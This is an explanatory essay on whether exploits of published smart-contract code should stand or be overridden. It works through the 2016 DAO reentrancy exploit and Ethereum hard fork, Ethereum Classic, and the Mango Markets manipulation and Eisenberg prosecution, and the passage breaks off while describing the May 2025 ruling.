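# Code Is Law or Outside Override: Who Should Decide When a Transparent Mechanism Is Exploited

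## Transparent mechanisms, exploits and the meaning of "code is law"

A transparent mechanism is a system whose makers publish its rules as program code, so that every participant can read them before acting. The code then runs automatically. Most of the mechanisms that people argue about today are lending markets, exchanges and investment funds that hold money on blockchains, with no bank or manager approving each payment. Anyone can search the rules for moves that the makers never intended, and a single such move has sometimes been worth more than $200 million. Some people hold that the outcome of such a move should stand because the code allowed it. Others want somebody outside the code to be able to undo the outcome or punish whoever caused it.

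### Blockchains, smart contracts and validators

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain built to run programs, each computer in the network maintains the current state of the ledger. That state is a list of numbered accounts with their balances and, for some accounts, stored data and a program (*Smart Contracts Claimed Vulnerable by the CVE Database*, 2026). To change the state, a user sends a transaction signed with a private key, a secret number that proves control of an account. Transactions are all-or-nothing, so one that fails partway leaves no effect on the ledger (*Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, 2026). Validators (miners, on older systems) operate the computers that check and order the transactions. If one validator altered an old entry, the others would reject the altered copy.

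A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them automatically when certain conditions hold. The Ethereum project's *Introduction to smart contracts* compares it to a vending machine, which releases the item once the buyer has paid the price, without a clerk. The same inputs always give the same result, and anyone can inspect the terms beforehand. But according to the same guide, raw transaction data is so hard to read that people often approve transactions without understanding them, a habit known as "blind signing". So rather few participants have the skill to check the rules for themselves.

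Once a developer has deployed a program to an address on Ethereum, nobody can change the program at that address, even to repair a known flaw. Developers who want to be able to make changes later usually set up a proxy in advance, as *Upgrading smart contracts* explains. Users deal with a permanent front contract that stores the data and fetches its instructions from a separate contract. Whoever controls the link between the two can point the front contract to new instructions, so users have to trust that controller. Some systems therefore add a timelock, a compulsory delay before a change takes effect, which gives unhappy users time to leave but also slows urgent repairs.

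*A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) covered 50 million contracts and classed 14.2% as proxies. But many proxies exist only to make cheap copies of a program, and nobody can upgrade those. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) put the upgradeable share at 3% of 44 million contracts. Both figures count contracts rather than money, and proxies are used more than other contracts, so 3% may well understate how much activity runs on code that somebody can replace.

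Makers who don't build in a power to intervene usually lack it when they need it. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes a November 2025 attack on the exchange Balancer, whose asset pools had a pause switch that worked only for a fixed period after launch. The exploit succeeded in older pools, where that period had ended, but the team contained the loss in newer pools by using the switch, which still worked there.

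### Exploits and stolen access

An exploit is a sequence of moves that the code allows but its makers did not intend, and that someone uses for gain.

Ten programs share a pot of 100 units. Under the published code, the pot pays 10 units to each program that registers, until nothing is left. The makers expect every program to register once, but the code never checks whether a program has registered before. One program's owner notices this, and the program registers ten times in a row. It collects all 100 units, and the other nine get nothing. Every payment followed the code, nobody broke into the system, and the other owners could have found the same gap.

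In a second version of the story, the program registers once, then steals another program's password and collects that program's 10 units too. This is theft by stolen access. The code worked as its makers intended, paying whoever presents a valid password, and reading the rules would not have revealed the attack. Arguing that "the code allowed it" because it accepted the password would also excuse every forged signature.

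News reports use "hack" both for stolen access and for using code as written, but stolen access causes larger losses. Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, sorted 218 incidents from January 2022 to March 2026, with losses of about $7.76 billion, by main cause. Stolen private keys accounted for 24.4% of the losses, and phishing and other deception of staff or users for another 19.5%. Neither cause is visible in source code. The categories that most plainly consist of using code as written (price manipulation, errors of logic and arithmetic, and two related techniques) add up to roughly 23%. Much of the rest, such as access control failures, could belong to either group.

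The first half of 2026 looks similar. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) counts 135 incidents and about $940 million in losses, about 61% of which came from two cases. Kelp DAO lost $292 million after attackers compromised off-chain machines that verified messages between blockchains, and then forged a message. Drift lost $285 million after attackers gained the signing authority of its administrators. Drift is harder to classify than it first looks, because the attackers used that authority to control the collateral and price settings. The contracts then operated under rules the attackers had chosen, so the attackers were not exploiting rules that everyone could read beforehand. By contrast, Truebit lost $26 million through an arithmetic flaw in an old contract, which is an exploit in the strict sense.

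### How "code is law" changed its meaning

The law professor Lawrence Lessig made the phrase "code is law" famous with *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He argued that the internet had no inherent nature, because people had designed its software and hardware and could design them differently. He was responding to the belief, common at the time, that the internet was by nature beyond anyone's control.

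The revised edition, *Code version 2.0* (2006), illustrates the idea with two university networks from the mid-1990s. At the University of Chicago, anyone could plug a computer into a wall socket and use the internet anonymously. Harvard Law School's network admitted only registered machines and traced what each of them did. The difference came from what administrators at each university valued, not from a statute, and the design of each network enforced their choice. In this sense software regulates behaviour as law does. Lessig credited earlier versions of the idea to William Mitchell and Joel Reidenberg, and he granted the lawyers' objection that code and law differ in important ways. For instance, a restriction in code may not reflect anyone's considered values, whereas a legal restriction reflects the values of the society that imposes it. He proposed only that we learn something by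 ignoring the differences for a while.

Lessig was writing nine years before Bitcoin, as the lawyer Byrne (2023) points out in *In DeFi, code is not law*. He did not think that code deserved deference, and his Harvard Magazine essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, ends with the demand that "we should interrogate the architecture of cyberspace as we interrogate the code of Congress". He favoured code that people can read because he thought they could not judge it otherwise, and *The Code Is the Law* (1999) asks programmers to publish their regulations "so the regulated can choose".

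By 2016, "code is law" had taken on a different meaning. Morris (2016), in *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail*, reported it as the entire idea of blockchains. Morris was writing about the exploit of The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, and the decision of most Ethereum operators to rewrite the ledger to undo it. A minority refused and kept the old ledger running under the name Ethereum Classic. The Ethereum Classic Declaration of Independence states that code is law and that nobody may reverse the ledger's history for any reason. A later statement, Ethereum Classic's *Code is Law*, calls the code of a smart contract the "ultimate arbiter" of what happens on the chain and rules out bailouts and refunds unless the contract provides for them.

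In the debate over exploits, "code is law" is the view that whatever the published code permits is legitimate and final. These are separate claims, and some of the phrase's best-known defenders hold only the second. Arvicco (2016), in *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, compares the code of Ethereum Classic to gravity. A piano pushed out of a window will fall, but the person who pushed it could not successfully argue in court that the push was legal because it broke no law of physics. On this view, the ledger should keep every transaction, and the ordinary courts should deal with thieves.

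Defendants have also made the bolder claim that conduct a protocol permits is lawful by definition. The lawyers Carla Reyes, Andrea Tosato and Andrew Hinkes, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *We Need to Stop Confusing Code for Law*, cite the prosecution of the Peraire-Bueno brothers, who argued this about the Ethereum protocol. The jury could not agree on a verdict.

Lessig's observation supports neither claim. Applied to the shared pot, it means that the missing check allows ten registrations as effectively as a statute could, which is a fact about what a program can do. The conclusion that the program's owner may keep the 100 units needs a further premise, such as that the other nine owners agreed to accept whatever the code did, or that anyone with the power to correct the result would eventually abuse it. Such premises might be true, but they need their own arguments.

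Reyes, Tosato and Hinkes describe the same gap using the ideas of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A rule binds as law because it comes from a source that the legal system recognises, and code does not meet that test merely by running successfully. Legislatures and contracting parties can give code legal force, for example by agreeing that executing a program counts as performing a contract. This seems right as an account of how courts should treat code. It leaves open whether validators should ever rewrite a ledger, which is a question about how to run a system and would remain even if every court agreed with Hart.

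Myers, in *"Code Is Law" Shall Be The Whole Of The Law*, calls the phrase normative for Ethereum Classic and descriptive for Ethereum, and doubts that the normative version holds up when people are involved. When attackers rolled back over a thousand blocks of Ethereum Classic's ledger, its developers hired lawyers. That response is consistent with Arvicco's version of "code is law", which always left theft to the courts, but it is much harder to reconcile with the view that any move the code permits is legitimate.

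### Kinds of override

An override is any act from outside the running code that reverses, freezes, compensates for or punishes an outcome the code produced. These four acts affect the ledger differently.

| Act | In the shared pot | The ledger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | The 100 units return to the pot | Shows a different outcome |
| Freeze | The program still holds 100 units but cannot move them | Shows the same balances, now stuck |
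| Compensate | Someone pays the other nine programs out of other money | Keeps the original payments |
| Punish | A court fines or jails the program's owner | Keeps the original payments |

Overrides also differ by who acts. Operators, the people with technical power over the system, can be developers who hold special keys, validators, or a security council, a small elected group whose joint signatures can change the code in an emergency. Elem and Talmon study only interventions by operators, and sort them by who can trigger them (a fixed set of keyholders, a delegated body or a general vote) and by how much they affect, from one account to the whole network.

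Operators can reverse an outcome through a hard fork, which changes the blockchain's rules in a way that old software rejects. The chain splits if some operators refuse the change. Gnosis Chain used a hard fork in December 2025 to recover $9.4 million. Operators can also freeze assets through a soft fork, which tightens the rules so that validators refuse certain transactions while old software still accepts the chain. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains that found an active freezing function on 16 of them and found that one could easily be added to another 19. Freezes also occur without an exploit. In January 2026 Tether, which issues a token tied to the dollar, froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company.

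Arbitrators the participants agreed on beforehand have whatever power the code gives them. If a contract holds the disputed assets until the arbitrators rule, they can send the assets to either party. If the assets have already left the contract, somebody else has to enforce the ruling.

Courts cannot edit a ledger, so they act on people. They can order someone to return assets, which adds a new transaction without erasing the old ones. They can also award damages, sometimes against unexpected parties. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a case that Reyes, Tosato and Hinkes discuss, the court treated the members of an unincorporated venture as partners, which exposed each of them to liability for a $55 million hack. Courts can also imprison people, but this does not change the ledger either. US prosecutors charged Avraham Eisenberg over his trades on the exchange Mango Markets, and a conviction would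 not have removed those trades from the record. A person can therefore consistently want the exploiter in prison and the ledger left alone, which is roughly Arvicco's position.

Four answers to the question of who should decide have serious defenders:

- The code should stand, and nobody should alter the outcome it produced.
- The people who run the system should be able to step in, because they can act quickly and they know what the code was for.
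- Public courts should decide, applying the same law of fraud, theft and contract that governs everyone else.
- Participants should write an arbitration procedure into the code at the start, so that an override is itself one of the published rules.

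## The DAO exploit and the split of Ethereum

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, with no managers and no company behind it. Developers at Slock.it, a German start-up, wrote the code, and the fund opened on 30 April 2016. Investors received 100 tokens for each unit of ether, Ethereum's currency, that they sent, and token holders voted on which projects to fund. About 11,000 people put in more than $150 million, according to *The DAO*, an excerpt from Gerard's sceptical book on blockchains. That made it the largest crowdfunding up to then, and it held about 14% of all the ether in existence. *The DAO hack* (Junion, 2021) recounts that the lead developer, Christoph Jentzsch, had expected about $5 million and later regretted not setting a cap.

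If enough token holders voted and a majority agreed, the contract paid a project automatically. Holders who disliked a proposal but could not outvote its supporters could use a process called a split. This moved their share of the ether into a "child DAO", a copy of the fund running the same code, from which they could withdraw it after some waiting periods. The designers meant the split to protect minorities, but an attacker exploited it.

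The fund promised on its website that it would operate "solely with the steadfast iron will of unstoppable code". Under its terms, the contract code on the blockchain governed the fund, and every other description was educational material. If a description and the code conflicted, "The DAO's code controls and sets forth all terms of The DAO Creation". *Ethereum*, a mailing-list post by nettime's substance investor (2016), reproduces an open letter containing the full passage. The terms are about as plain a statement of "code is law" as one could write, at least as between the fund and its investors.

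Several people saw problems early. On 27 May three researchers, Dino Mark, Vlad Zamfir and Emin Gün Sirer, called for a moratorium on the fund, partly because they thought its voting rules gave investors bad incentives. Zamfir was also one of the fund's curators, the well-known Ethereum figures who lent it their names and checked proposals. On 9 June another developer described a flaw that affected many Ethereum contracts, including The DAO. Three days later Stephan Tual of Slock.it announced that no DAO funds were at risk. Slock.it wrote a fix, but only for the next version of the software. Nobody could edit the contract that held the money, and moving the fund to new code would have taken a two-week vote.

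### How the contract paid the same balance twice

The split function first looked up the caller's token balance and sent the matching amount of ether to the child DAO. It then paid the caller any investment rewards due. It set the caller's balance to zero only after both transfers.

The attacker exploited the second step. When an Ethereum contract pays an account that is itself a program, that program can run before the contract's function continues. The attacker's program called the split function again. The balance had not changed, so the contract sent the same ether a second time and repeated the reward payment, which let the attacker's program run again. Programmers call this a recursive call, or reentrancy.

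Suppose that the fund holds 100 ether and the attacker has a recorded balance of 10:

| Step | Sent to the attacker's child DAO so far | Attacker's recorded balance | Left in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The attacker calls split | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 2. The attacker's program calls split again before the first call ends | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| 3. It calls split a third time | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| 4. It stops, and all three calls run to the end | 30 | 0 | 70 |

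Ethereum limits how deeply calls can nest, so one round could multiply the attacker's stake only about thirtyfold. The attacker got around this limit with another ordinary feature, the transfer of tokens. Just before the nested calls finished, the attacker's program moved its tokens to a second account, so the last step set a balance to zero that was already empty. The program then moved the tokens back and began again.

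Slock.it's repair would not have stopped the attack. It made the reward function record a reward before paying it, but a second call would still have triggered a payment of zero ether, which was enough to run the attacker's program. The split function would still have reduced the main balance only after that payment. Reviewers had tended to check functions one at a time, but the vulnerability came from how these two functions worked together.

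This was an exploit in the strict sense, since the attacker stole no password and every investor could have read the code. Sirer (2026) recalls in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again* that a colleague had warned of reentrant contracts in August 2014. Experts therefore knew about this type of flaw, and 11,000 people still put their money in. Their investment is weak evidence that they accepted the risk, because very few of them can have understood what the order of those three steps implied.

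### The drain and the letter

The attacker proposed a split under the title "Lonely, so Lonely" and waited through the required week of debate. Nobody else joined. On 17 June 2016 the program began to drain the fund, at about $8 million an hour by Junion's account, and after about six hours it stopped for reasons that remain unclear. By then about 3.6 million ether, roughly 30% of the fund, were in the attacker's child DAO. The next day Morris (2016), in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, put the loss at more than $60 million, while other accounts give $50 million to $55 million. The price of ether fell from about $21 to $15 on the news, which probably explains most of the difference.

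Anyone who had followed the news could now try the same attack on the other 70% of the fund. A group of developers that included Alex Van de Sande, another of the fund's curators, decided to take the money first and give it back. They planned to join a split that was about to close, but Van de Sande's internet connection failed in the last half hour. Four days after the first attack, other people started draining the fund. The group tried again, using tokens donated by large holders, and got 7.2 million ether out. Their transactions look much like the attacker's on the ledger, because they used the same flaw to take far more than their tokens entitled them to. The difference was that the group intended to return the money, and no program could have checked that intention.

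The attacker couldn't spend the ether yet, and everything that followed depended on this delay. A child DAO ran the same code as its parent, so nobody could submit a proposal in it for the first 27 days, and a proposal to send the ether elsewhere would then have taken two more weeks.

On 18 June somebody claiming to be the attacker posted an open letter. The writer claimed to have found a feature "where splitting is rewarded with additional ether" and to have "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether", and said a law firm had advised that this complied with US criminal and tort law. Citing the clause that gave the code priority over every description of it, the writer argued that any soft or hard fork would be a seizure of lawful property and threatened to sue those who took part.

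The letter was probably not genuine. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, pointed out that its cryptographic signature began with a value that no standard encoding uses, as CryptoCoinsNews reported, and others then found the signature invalid. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what the attacker thought, but its argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, and opponents of a fork made much the same case. One weakness of the argument is that Ethereum's miners had not agreed to the terms, which bound The DAO and its investors. Even if the clause gave the attacker a good claim against the other investors, it would not obviously oblige miners to keep running software that recorded the ether as the attacker's.

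### The soft fork and why it failed

Developers, members of the Ethereum Foundation (the non-profit that funds much of Ethereum's development), the fund's architects and people from the exchanges discussed what to do in a private Skype group. They considered and rejected a rollback, which would have returned the whole ledger to its state before the attack and cancelled everyone else's payments along with the attacker's. In his announcement of 17 June, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, Buterin (2016) promised in capital letters that there would be no rollback.

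That left three options. With no fork, investors stood to lose 30% to 100% of their money, according to an estimate by Tjaden Hess, River Keefer and Emin Gün Sirer on the blog Hacking Distributed (2016). A soft fork would permanently freeze the attacker's ether, and the rescuers could return the rest, about 0.70 ether for each ether invested. A hard fork could return everything.

The Skype group wanted a soft fork first, to gain time, and then a hard fork. On 24 June, Szilágyi (2016) announced in *DAO Wars* a new release of Geth, the most widely used Ethereum program, that let miners vote on the freeze. They voted by adjusting the gas limit, a cap on the computation in each block. If miners lowered the limit from its usual 4.7 million to 4 million or less by block 1,800,000, around 30 June, every updated miner would start refusing transactions that took ether out of The DAO or its children.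 Miners who did nothing were counted as voting against. The freeze would at first have affected innocent child DAOs too, and Szilágyi proposed to exempt those in a later release.

Two days before the deadline, Hess, Keefer and Sirer showed in their Hacking Distributed post that the freeze would expose miners to a denial-of-service attack, meaning a flood of junk that keeps a system from doing its work. Their argument starts from the fees. Anyone who sends a transaction on Ethereum pays for the computation it uses, and pays even if the transaction fails, so flooding the network is expensive. The soft fork would have created a kind of transaction for which nobody paid:

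1. An attacker sends a program that performs a very long calculation and touches the frozen fund in its last line.
2. A miner runs the calculation, reaches the last line and finds that the soft fork forbids the transaction.
3. The miner cannot record it as an ordinary failure and charge the fee, because Ethereum's rules contained no such type of failure. Other computers would reject the block.
4. So the miner throws the transaction away unpaid and starts on the next one.

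The attacker could also offer a very high fee, knowing it would never be paid. Miners would then select these transactions first, and blocks might end up empty.

The three researchers thought miners could not have recognised the junk before running it. A program can disguise the address it will call, or call it only after a certain block number, and in general nobody can predict what an arbitrary program will do without running it. They considered partial remedies such as lowering the limit on computation per transaction or banning addresses that had sent junk, but neither removed the cause. They worried less about the original attacker than about "griefers", who might bet on a fall in the price of ether and then severely slow the network.

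The Foundation confirmed the flaw the same day. In *Security Alert*, Lange (2016) rated its likelihood and severity as high and noted that miners could avoid the problem by voting down the soft fork. Miners did vote it down, and the freeze never took effect.

A week later, Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) extended the point to every attempt by a majority of miners to exclude transactions based on what the transactions do when run. The argument doesn't cover exclusion based on who signed a transaction, because a miner can see the signer before running it and can refuse a particular person's transactions with very little computation. It therefore doesn't rule out the account freezes that operate on some newer blockchains.

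### The hard fork of 20 July

The only remaining choices were a hard fork or no fork, and the delay in the attacker's child DAO was running out. Motherboard reported that from 21 July an attacker could have split again into new accounts missing from any prepared list. Tual told the site that the fund would be "a moving target" after that date.

Wilcke (2016) published the plan on 15 July in *To fork or not to fork*. Developers had listed The DAO, all its child DAOs and the reserve accounts attached to them as of block 1,880,000. At the start of block 1,920,000, computers that accepted the fork would move all the ether in those accounts to a refund contract. Token holders could then exchange 100 tokens for one ether, the rate at which the fund had first sold them. The curators would distribute what was left over in special cases.

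Ethereum's hard fork took place on 20 July 2016. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that the fork moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85% of miners were working on the forked chain. Within six hours, investors had made 1,188 withdrawals and taken out about 43% of the money, according to CoinDesk's count from the ledger.

*EIP-779*, the formal record of the fork (Detrio, 2017), calls it an "irregular state change". The fork left the rules for transactions and blocks unchanged and added one movement of ether that no account holder had signed and no contract had triggered. The attacker's transactions of 17 June are still on the ledger for anyone to read, as is every unrelated payment made in the following month, although popular accounts often say the fork rewrote history and erased the attack's transactions. In the shared-pot example, the equivalent would be leaving the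 ten registrations in the record and moving the 100 units back to the pot by hand.

For people who believe code should be final, the fork was hardly better than a rollback. They objected that people had taken ether from an account without its holder's key, and a clear record of the taking does not change that. But the difference matters for third parties, because a rollback would have cancelled a month of their transactions, while the fork changed only the listed accounts.

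### The vote

Wilcke wrote that neither the Foundation nor any other single body could make this decision, and that the developers would turn to the community. They would use Carbonvote, a website that counted one vote per ether, to decide whether the new version of Geth joined the fork by default. Even if it did, anyone could use a command to make the same software follow the old chain.

Carbonvote showed 87% for the fork, a figure that Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported at the time and later accounts repeat. Commonly repeated estimates put turnout at around 5% of all ether. On those figures, holders of only about 4% of all ether voted for the fork. The short notice cannot have helped turnout. Wilcke set the count for block 1,894,000, which the network, at that summer's pace of about 6,000 blocks a day, reached around 16 July, one day after the post.

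The vote could also be criticized as self-interested. Gerard notes that several leading figures of the Foundation were curators of The DAO, heavily invested in it, or both, and concludes that code is law only "until the whales are in danger of losing money". Buterin was a curator. These figures had a conflict of interest, and counting by ether gave the largest holders the most votes. It is less clear that the conflict changed the outcome, because a vote on the software's default could not make anyone run it.

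The 85% figure for miners partly reflects what miners thought other miners would do. Miners had income at stake, and blocks on an abandoned chain could turn out to be worthless, so they had a strong reason to go wherever they expected the others to go. Ethpool, a mining pool whose members combine their computing power, asked its members whether to support the fork. Of the mining power that voted, 65% was against. Ethpool supported the fork anyway, explaining that the other major pools were doing so and that it would not risk its members' income.

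Together, the numbers show that a large majority of the people who ran Ethereum were willing to go along, which was enough for an override of this kind. None of the numbers amounts to a mandate the way a well-attended election does.

### How far the precedent reaches

The July 2016 fork showed that ether could be taken back after a contract had paid it out. The people who run a blockchain can override a result of its code if enough of them install the same software. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* traces Ethereum's "social layer" to this episode. The term is Buterin's and refers to the people who collectively define and uphold the network's priorities.

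The 2016 fork does not show whether Ethereum would fork again, because the circumstances were unusually favourable. The stolen ether sat for more than a month in accounts that everyone could identify. If the attacker had been able to sell it on the first day, a fork would have taken it from innocent buyers. The fund held about a seventh of all ether, so a large share of the community was either invested in it or exposed to what a thief with 5% of the currency might do to the price. Ethereum was also only a year old and had few other applications that a split could damage. Exploits today usually have none of these features, and the thief can often move the money within minutes.

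Attitudes seem to have shifted as well. The Defiant's *Ethereans Reject DAO-Style Hard Fork* reports on a 2019 poll about how much ether would have to be at stake before respondents would support such an intervention. Of almost 14,600 people, 63% answered that it is never acceptable. The question was hypothetical, and some respondents might vote differently if their own savings were in the contract. But Ethereum has not repeated the bailout, even though later exploits have cost more in dollars than the DAO exploit did.

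### Ethereum Classic

Some miners refused the fork and kept extending the old chain, where the attacker still held the 3.6 million ether. Their supporters named it Ethereum Classic. The Ethereum Classic declaration presents the chain as the continuation of the original blockchain from block 1,920,000 and thanks the Foundation for creating that blockchain. Within days, the exchange Poloniex listed Ethereum Classic's currency, ETC, which began trading at about $2. The forked chain kept the name Ethereum and the currency code ETH.

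The split copied everyone's holdings. A person with 10 ether before the fork now had 10 ETH and 10 ETC and could spend them separately. Investors in The DAO could claim a full refund on Ethereum, but the fund was still looted on the ETC chain. The attacker lost everything on Ethereum and kept ETC worth about $7 million at the early price, so the override removed most of the attacker's gain but not all of it.

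The rescuers' 7.2 million ether also existed on both chains. They sent 2.9 million ETC to the exchange Poloniex and tried to trade it for ETH. About 14% was traded before Poloniex froze the rest, which it later returned. The rescuers then set up a refund contract on Ethereum Classic for The DAO's investors. Ethereum Classic's supporters had refused to change the ledger, but investors there still recovered part of their money without such a change, through people who acted outside The DAO's code.

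Copied accounts caused a problem called replay. Both chains used the same keys and transaction format, so a signed transaction that was valid on one was usually valid on the other. If Alice paid Bob 10 ETH, Bob could copy the signed transaction to Ethereum Classic and collect 10 ETC from her too. Six days after the fork, Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, advised people who wanted to use their ETC to send their holdings through a "splitter" contract, which moved the two currencies to different accounts. He also encouraged Ethereum Classic to change its transaction format, and committed the Foundation's resources to the forked chain. Ethereum dealt with replay in its second upgrade after the fork, which Jameson (2016), in *Hard Fork No. 4*, announced for 22 November. From then on, users could sign a transaction for one specific chain. The developers might have avoided months of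 accidental losses by including this protection in the July fork, but few of them seem to have expected the old chain to survive.

Ethereum Classic is less secure because it is small. Someone who controls more than half of a chain's mining power can deposit coins at an exchange, sell them and withdraw the proceeds, while secretly building an alternative ledger in which the deposit never took place. Once the secret version contains more work than the public one, the attacker publishes it and the other miners' software switches to it, leaving the exchange without the coins. This attack costs too much to be worthwhile on a large chain, but it was affordable on Ethereum Classic because attackers could rent machines that had been mining ETH and use them to mine ETC. Attackers did this in January 2019 and three times in August 2020.

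These majority attacks are awkward for a community that split off to keep its history intact. The 2016 fork removed no transactions from Ethereum's ledger, but thieves used the attacks to remove transactions from Ethereum Classic's. Whether a ledger stays unaltered depends on how much it would cost to alter, as well as on the principles of the people who run it.

Ethereum replaced mining with validators in 2022, and Ethereum Classic did not. In April 2026 Sirer put the market value of Ethereum Classic at "far less than 1%" of Ethereum's. Sirer is not neutral, since he opened champagne with Buterin on the day of the fork, but the gap is too wide for his bias to matter. The gap doesn't show that the market rejected "code is law", because the forked chain also kept the name, the Foundation's money and most of the developers. Any chain that started without them would have struggled, whatever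 its policy on exploits.

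## The Mango Markets trades and the prosecution of Avraham Eisenberg

Nobody has stood trial for the DAO exploit, so no criminal court has ruled on the open letter's argument that the code entitled the attacker to the ether. Avraham Eisenberg, a trader in his twenties, made much the same argument under his own name after taking about $110 million from the exchange Mango Markets in October 2022. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024, but the trial judge overturned the whole verdict thirteen months later. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* calls this a rare courtroom victory for supporters of "code is law". The judge's decision was much narrower than that, although many people read it that way.

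### How Mango Markets lent money

Mango Markets ran as a set of smart contracts on the Solana blockchain. Users deposited cryptocurrency, and other users could borrow it without a credit check. The contracts added up the current value of a borrower's holdings on the platform and lent up to a share of that value. *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes these holdings as the only security for the loan. If the holdings became worthless after the borrower had withdrawn the loan, the depositors bore the loss.

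The holdings could include perpetuals, which are futures contracts with no end date. A trader who is "long" a perpetual gains when the price of the underlying token rises, and the trader on the other side, who is "short", loses the same amount. Mango counted gains as collateral even before the trader closed the position, so a trader whose long position had gained $1 million could borrow against that million.

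To calculate the gains, the contracts needed a market price. A program on a blockchain cannot look one up by itself, so it relies on a price oracle, the source from which a smart contract reads the price. One of the perpetuals on Mango tracked the price of MNGO, the platform's own token, whose holders voted on how to run the platform. The oracle took the price of MNGO from a few exchanges where little of it was traded, so someone with a few million dollars could push the price up a long way, at least briefly.

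### The trades of October 2022

Suppose, using round numbers, that one person controls two accounts. The first account buys 100 million MNGO perpetuals from the second at 4 cents each, so the first is long and the second is short by the same amount. The person then buys MNGO tokens on the outside exchanges until the price reaches 50 cents, and later sells them until the price falls to 2 cents.

| Price of MNGO | Long account | Short account | Both together |
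|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cents, at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 cents, after the purchases | $46 million gain | $46 million loss | 0 |
| 2 cents, after the sales | $2 million loss | $2 million gain | 0 |

The two accounts together never gain anything, but Mango assessed each one separately. At 50 cents, the long account would show a $46 million profit. Mango would lend against it, and the person could move the loan off the platform. When the price fell again, the profit would disappear and nothing would back the loan. The short account would then be in profit, and the person could borrow against that as well. The second loan would be much smaller, because a short position opened at 4 cents can gain at most 4 cents per contract, while the gain on a long position has no limit.

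Eisenberg did this on 11 October 2022 with nearly 500 million perpetuals, starting at a price of just under 4 cents. He bought MNGO on three other exchanges, and the price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. At 50 cents, a long position of that size has a paper gain of over $200 million. He borrowed against the gain and began selling his MNGO minutes later, according to another law firm's summary, Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case*. The price collapsed, and he borrowed again from the short account. In the end, he took effectively all the assets on the platform.

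The collateral was poor even apart from the inflated price. The long account's profit was owed by the short account, which Eisenberg also controlled and which held far too little to pay it. Even if MNGO had stayed at 50 cents, the trade would not have repaid the depositors.

Mango's contracts calculated correctly, and the weakness was in the price they used, whereas The DAO's flaw was in the order of its program's steps. Anyone could have found out beforehand which exchanges Mango's oracle relied on, so the trades fit the definition of an exploit. But Mango's code did not govern all of the trades, because Eisenberg had to move the price of MNGO on exchanges with their own rules and customers. This later became important in court.

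### The members' vote and the public defence

The people who ran Mango paused the platform after the trades, but this could not bring back assets that had already left. The members instead bargained with Eisenberg and voted on public proposals. Under the one that passed, he returned cryptocurrency worth $67 million, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. He kept the rest, somewhat over $40 million. The members agreed to cover the remaining shortfall from Mango's treasury and promised not to pursue a criminal investigation or try to freeze his funds.

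Four days after the trades, Eisenberg acknowledged them on Twitter. He called them a "highly profitable trading strategy" and "legal open market actions", and said he had used the protocol as its developers had designed it, even if they had not foreseen all the consequences of their settings. This is close to the strong version of "code is law", on which anything the published code permits is legitimate. The settlement is only weak evidence that he doubted the trades were legal. He gave back about 60% of the money and wanted a promise about criminal investigations, which he would have had less reason to do if he was sure, but people also settle claims they expect to win because fighting them is expensive.

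The promise did not protect him from prosecution. In the United States, prosecutors bring criminal charges on behalf of the public, and victims cannot waive those charges. At most, Mango's members could give up their own claims against him and decline to complain to the police. Mango Labs, a company that developed the platform, disputed even the waiver of those claims when it sued Eisenberg in January 2023, arguing that the members had agreed under duress.

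### The charges and the trial

The Department of Justice charged Eisenberg with commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. The first two charges concerned the price of the perpetuals, which US law can treat as a type of commodity contract. Wire fraud means using electronic communication in a scheme to get money or property by deception. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York described the prosecution as the department's first cryptocurrency open-market manipulation case.

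In an open-market manipulation, the accused moves a price through real trades, without lying to anyone. WilmerHale considers such cases especially hard to prove, because prosecutors have to show that a price did not come from legitimate supply and demand, and every purchase adds to demand whatever the buyer's motive. Prosecutors therefore often look for a false statement that the trader implied. In Eisenberg's case, they charged him with manipulation and also alleged an implied false statement.

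At trial, prosecutors presented the case as old-fashioned fraud carried out on a blockchain. They said Eisenberg inflated the price of his collateral, took loans he never intended to repay, and implied by clicking "borrow" that the collateral was worth something. The defence answered that Mango did not prohibit anything he did. It also argued that the platform was "permissionless and automatic", so no representation could have affected whether he received the loans.

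The jury convicted him on all three charges. His lawyers then filed a 77-page motion for acquittal or a new trial. Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial* quotes their first argument, that "not a single act" in connection with the crimes had taken place in the Southern District of New York. Eisenberg had made the trades from Puerto Rico.

### The ruling of 23 May 2025

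Judge Arun Subramanian, who had presided over the trial, granted the motion in a 35-page opinion.

| Charge | Jury, April 2024 | Judge, May 2025 | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodities fraud | Guilty | Conviction vacated | Wrong venue |
| Commodities manipulation | Guilty | Conviction vacated | Wrong venue |
| Wire fraud | Guilty | Acquitted | Wrong venue, and no proof of a material misrepresentation |

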